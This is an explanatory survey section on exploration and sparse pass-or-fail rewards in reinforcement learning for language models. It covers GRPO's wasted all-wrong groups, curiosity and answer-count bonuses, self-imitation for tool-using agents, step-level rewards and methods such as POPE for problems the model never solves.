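*VLAW* (2026) uses a general model with 4 billion parameters, given some extra training for the task, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. The model's input is 16 frames from the whole episode. Its yes-or-no answers counted too many failures as successes, so *VLAW* counts an episode as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 episodes that people had labelled, this threshold substantially reduced false positives.

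A judge like this can replace a programmed success check, which many real tasks lack. But it outputs only one judgment per episode, so the reward is still sparse.

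## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

Researchers train language models to solve maths problems much as they train agents to play games. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and an episode can last thousands of tokens, with a reward only at the end. A model that never gets a problem right has nothing to learn from, just like a Minecraft agent that never reaches a tree.

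### Scoring each answer against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular policy-gradient method that does without a learned value estimate. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced strongly. But if all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

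*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that a group is wasted, because its answers are all right or all wrong, as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's success rate on the question and G is the number of answers in the group. The table shows the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers.

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
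| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the model needs an average of about 63 groups of 16 answers before it can learn anything from the question. Long tasks can easily have success rates this low. *E3-TIR* (2026) calculates that a model with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

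Hard problems make up a large part of ordinary training sets. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used collection, and it solved fewer than half of them even once. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with only wrong answers and a model's relative performance during training. This doesn't prove that the attempts wasted on these problems hold the model back, since a weaker model would fail more often anyway.

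An all-wrong group also doesn't prove that the model can't answer a question. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time. Eight answers will all be wrong about two thirds of the time, but 256 answers will almost certainly include a right one.

Several methods save computation by avoiding wasted groups. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), the training recipe DAPO detects these groups and samples again, while GRESO predicts which questions will produce them and skips those questions. This approach concentrates training on questions of medium difficulty, but it doesn't help the model learn to answer questions it never gets right. Qu and colleagues object that it discards the hard problems.

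### A good start, then a shrinking range of answers

An untrained Minecraft agent presses buttons at random. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so its first attempts at a maths problem look like solutions and some are right. Pretraining on video gave VPT a similar advantage.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trained a model from random weights, first for several epochs on predicting the next word, then alternating between that and a game that rewarded its summaries. The reward didn't rise in any of four runs, and the model soon produced nonsense.

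A language model that gets stuck keeps giving the same few answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, studied this in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They counted how many training questions each model had solved at least once, then did the same for the original model, which answered the same questions equally often without further training. The trained models were ahead at first, but eventually they had solved fewer questions than the originals.

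GRPO makes no direct update on a question the model has never solved, but training on other questions can still affect its answers there because the same network answers every question. As the model became more certain about the questions it could solve, it also gave fewer different answers to those it couldn't. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation.

Researchers measure variety with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from DAPO, its pass@32 on test questions fell from a peak of 47.4% to 36.2% by the end of training. The share of single answers that were right fell much less, from 21.8% to 19.6%.

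This narrowing doesn't always happen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that act over several turns, for example by moving through a grid world or revising a program. Across three training algorithms and several models, the trained versions still outperformed the originals as the number of attempts grew.

### Curiosity-Driven Exploration: a bonus for improbable answers

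A model that writes text assigns a probability to every token, so it can measure how unusual its own answer is without an extra network. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), base a bonus on this. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise is

B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | the question and the earlier tokens),

where oₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. If it gave every token 0.5, B is 0.69.

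An answer can be improbable because it is nonsense, so the program caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward r:

new reward = r + ω · min(|r| / κ, αB).

Here κ sets the cap, α scales the surprise, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Unusual right answers earn more than predictable ones, and if wrong answers have a negative reward, the ones the model was most confident about earn the least. An entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because it depends on the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, not on which token it wrote.

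When every answer in a group is wrong, the cap's effect depends on the reward for a wrong answer. If that reward is 0, the cap is also 0, so the model still learns nothing from the group. If it is −1, the bonus can produce an update, but GRPO inflates the update by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers with bonuses of 0.05 and 0.15. Their rewards are −0.95 and −0.85, and their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong.

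Dai and colleagues also developed a bonus for PPO, which does learn a value estimate. They gave the value network several output heads and trained each on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates, which tends to be large for kinds of text the network has rarely seen. They prove that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the bonus approximates a pseudo-count bonus like those developed for Atari games. The bonus also shrank during training, as a count bonus would.

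They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on DAPO-MATH-17K and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
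| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with four value heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |

Ordinary training accounts for 39 points of the improvement and the surprise bonus for 2.4. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the bonus's gain amounts to less than one problem, and the results don't include the spread between training runs. The bonus made a larger difference to variety. With 16 attempts per problem, it raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once from 41.9% to 48.5%.

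The gain also depended on removing the bonus in time. When Dai and colleagues kept its weight constant, the average score was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then cut it abruptly.

### Counting final answers

Dai and colleagues first tried to count how often the model had used each line of reasoning. They turned each response into an embedding, sorted the embeddings into cells and counted the responses in each cell. This failed because most responses fell into the same or neighbouring cells.

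Song and colleagues count only final answers, because two long solutions almost never match word for word. Final answers repeat much more; even with many attempts, the original models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The basic bonus is min(1, 1/√N), where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. They don't train the model on the tokens of the final answer, because it could otherwise earn the bonus by writing an arbitrary number at the end of its usual reasoning.

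The basic bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, returning to a rarely visited room makes sense because there may be more to find. But a wrong answer to a maths question stays wrong, so a bonus for repeating it rewards a known mistake.

Song and colleagues therefore tried two other versions. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more than four times. The second penalizes repetition within a group, regardless of earlier answers. If three of eight answers are the same, each of the three loses 2/8 times a small weight. The table gives test results at the end of training on the DAPO questions, averaged over three runs.

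| Bonus | Llama, single answers | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, single answers | Qwen, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Basic count | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repetition | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The last two versions helped both models, though they raised pass@32 only slightly for Qwen, the 7-billion-parameter model. For Llama, the bonuses mainly slowed the loss of variety, and every version still ended well below the earlier peak of 47.4%.

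These bonuses can produce an update even when every answer is wrong, because the program adds them after GRPO has calculated the advantages. Song and colleagues tested this on 996 questions that Llama had failed to answer in 512 attempts each. The models with bonuses solved more of these questions than the model without a bonus, but training on this set didn't meaningfully improve any model's test scores.

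Other researchers have adapted most of the older bonuses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists versions based on entropy, Random Network Distillation and the novelty of embeddings. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes one that averages the model's internal activations over an answer and gives a larger bonus if few other answers to the same question have averages that point in a similar direction.

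### Self-imitation for models that use tools

A language model that succeeds once in hundreds of attempts could learn more from that success by training on it again. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adapts self-imitation for models that act over many turns. Its method, SPEAR, stores attempts that did better than their group's average and mixes them into later training.

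An old success becomes less informative as the model improves, so the program recalculates the stored success's advantage by subtracting the median of recent group averages from its reward. If the model now succeeds about 90% of the time, a stored success with a reward of 1 has an advantage of about 0.1. The rising value estimate in the original self-imitation loss has the same effect.

In SPEAR's tests of plain replay, the model overfitted to its few early successes and stopped exploring before it had learned to use the task's code interpreter. SPEAR therefore gives imitation little weight at first and increases that weight later. It also leaves out some of the tokens on which the model is becoming too certain.

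Qin and colleagues found that a small reward for using the interpreter could help or hurt. Without the reward, the model's faulty programs produced errors, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in plain text. With a constant reward for each use, it called the interpreter so often that it ran out of space before giving an answer, and its accuracy fell. They solved this by reducing the reward as training went on.

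The next table separates the two parts of the method. In ALFWorld, the model carries out household tasks described in text, and in WebShop it must find and buy a suitable product. GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing individual steps. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model and algorithm | Task | Without SPEAR | With imitation | With imitation and tool reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | ALFWorld | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
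| | WebShop | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | ALFWorld | 86.1 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| | WebShop | 67.4 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| | WebShop | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | ALFWorld | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| | WebShop | 75.2 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

Imitation improved results every time. The tool reward usually improved them further but twice made them worse. One of these two cases may be a copying error, because all seven figures published for the larger model with GRPO and imitation on ALFWorld, six of them for separate task types, match those for the smaller model with GiGPO and imitation.

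SPEAR also helps less when the baseline is stronger. Qin and colleagues built a better baseline by combining several known improvements to GiGPO, and SPEAR raised the larger model's success on ALFWorld over it only from 94.0% to 94.7%. On maths problems with a code interpreter, imitation alone lowered the AIME 2024 score by 0.1 to 1.2 points in all four comparisons but raised the AIME 2025 score by 0.9 to 5.4 points. With the tool reward as well, both scores rose in every comparison.

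None of this tests self-imitation on a task the model can't do. The smaller model completed 4.1% of the household tasks before training, so a group of eight attempts at an average task would include at least one success more than a quarter of the time.

### Rewards for single steps

GRPO treats every token in a failed answer as equally bad. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this discourages the correct steps that failed attempts often contain. GiGPO partly fixes the problem by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. If two attempts reach the same page in WebShop and only one succeeds, the model can learn which choice on that page was better. But *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the comparison is unreliable when few attempts share a state. The comparison also can't help if all the attempts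 fail, because their later rewards are all zero.

A reward for partial success avoids this problem. *TRCA* (2026) scores each step with a rubric, so one failed attempt can rank above another. For programming problems, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewards a program for the share of tests it passes. The model soon stopped improving with this reward alone, so the method then switches to a reward for passing every test. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly, so a shorter run would have missed the improvement.

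A model can earn partial rewards without finishing the task. *RSPO* (2026) notes that these rewards speed up training but may conflict with the reward for the final result. The best choice of reward may also depend on the model's size. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared dense, partly sparse and success-only rewards on a travel-planning task, along with a staged schedule that moves from dense to sparse. According to the summary in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), smaller models benefited from the staged rewards, while larger ones learned faster with simpler dense rewards.

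### When the model never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a puzzle that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved at the start. The puzzle describes a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model must write out the path from the centre to the end of a given branch.

They tried a version of GRPO, two methods with step-level rewards, and one that encourages varied answers. All four had a success rate of zero throughout. On a smaller star with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four learned the task.

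One of the step-level methods, VinePPO, shows why denser rewards may not help. It estimates the value of a partial solution by having the model finish it three times, then rewards each step for the change in value. This change is the difference in potential from reward-shaping theory, with the model's success rate as the potential Φ. If the model never succeeds from any partial solution, Φ is always zero and every step gets zero reward.

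The other step-level method can use a different model to finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models that could already solve 65% and 85% of the large puzzles. At least about half of the steps then earned a non-zero reward, but the model being trained still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating the same characters. They suspect that the helpers solved the puzzle too differently from the way it did.

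The model learned to solve the large puzzles with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards when half of its training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five nodes. Puzzles with two long branches or five very short ones didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on large puzzles, such as checking only two branches. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so a designer doesn't need to know the right size in advance.

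Qu and colleagues got the opposite result with maths problems that their model had failed to solve in 128 long attempts each. After ordinary training, the model could solve about 6% of them. Mixing in problems that it solved about 30% of the time sped up progress at first, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone.

They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of training to improve what already earns a reward and hold back everything else. In a test with only two problems, adding an easy, unrelated problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. This probably explains the disagreement, because the five-branch puzzles require the same search as the ten-branch ones, while one maths problem may have little in common with another.

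Qu and colleagues also found that the standard ways to encourage exploration did not help. An entropy bonus made the model's choice of tokens increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Allowing larger updates towards rare successes had much the same effect. Training directly for pass@k made the results worse, because this objective gives no reward for variety on a problem where every answer is wrong.

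Their own method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once. Half of the training uses these openings, and the other half uses the problem alone. This is much like starting a Minecraft agent near a tree, and it also depends on someone who already knows how to solve the task.

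With POPE, the model solved about 10% more of the hard training problems. On new competition problems, it scored up to 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the original model.

The model never trains on the human text, so it is less obvious why it gets better at solving problems without the openings. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model often revisits the earlier steps while continuing a solution, and so practises reaching a good position as well as finishing from one. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase anything from the opening. It then solved more problems with the openings but did worse without them.
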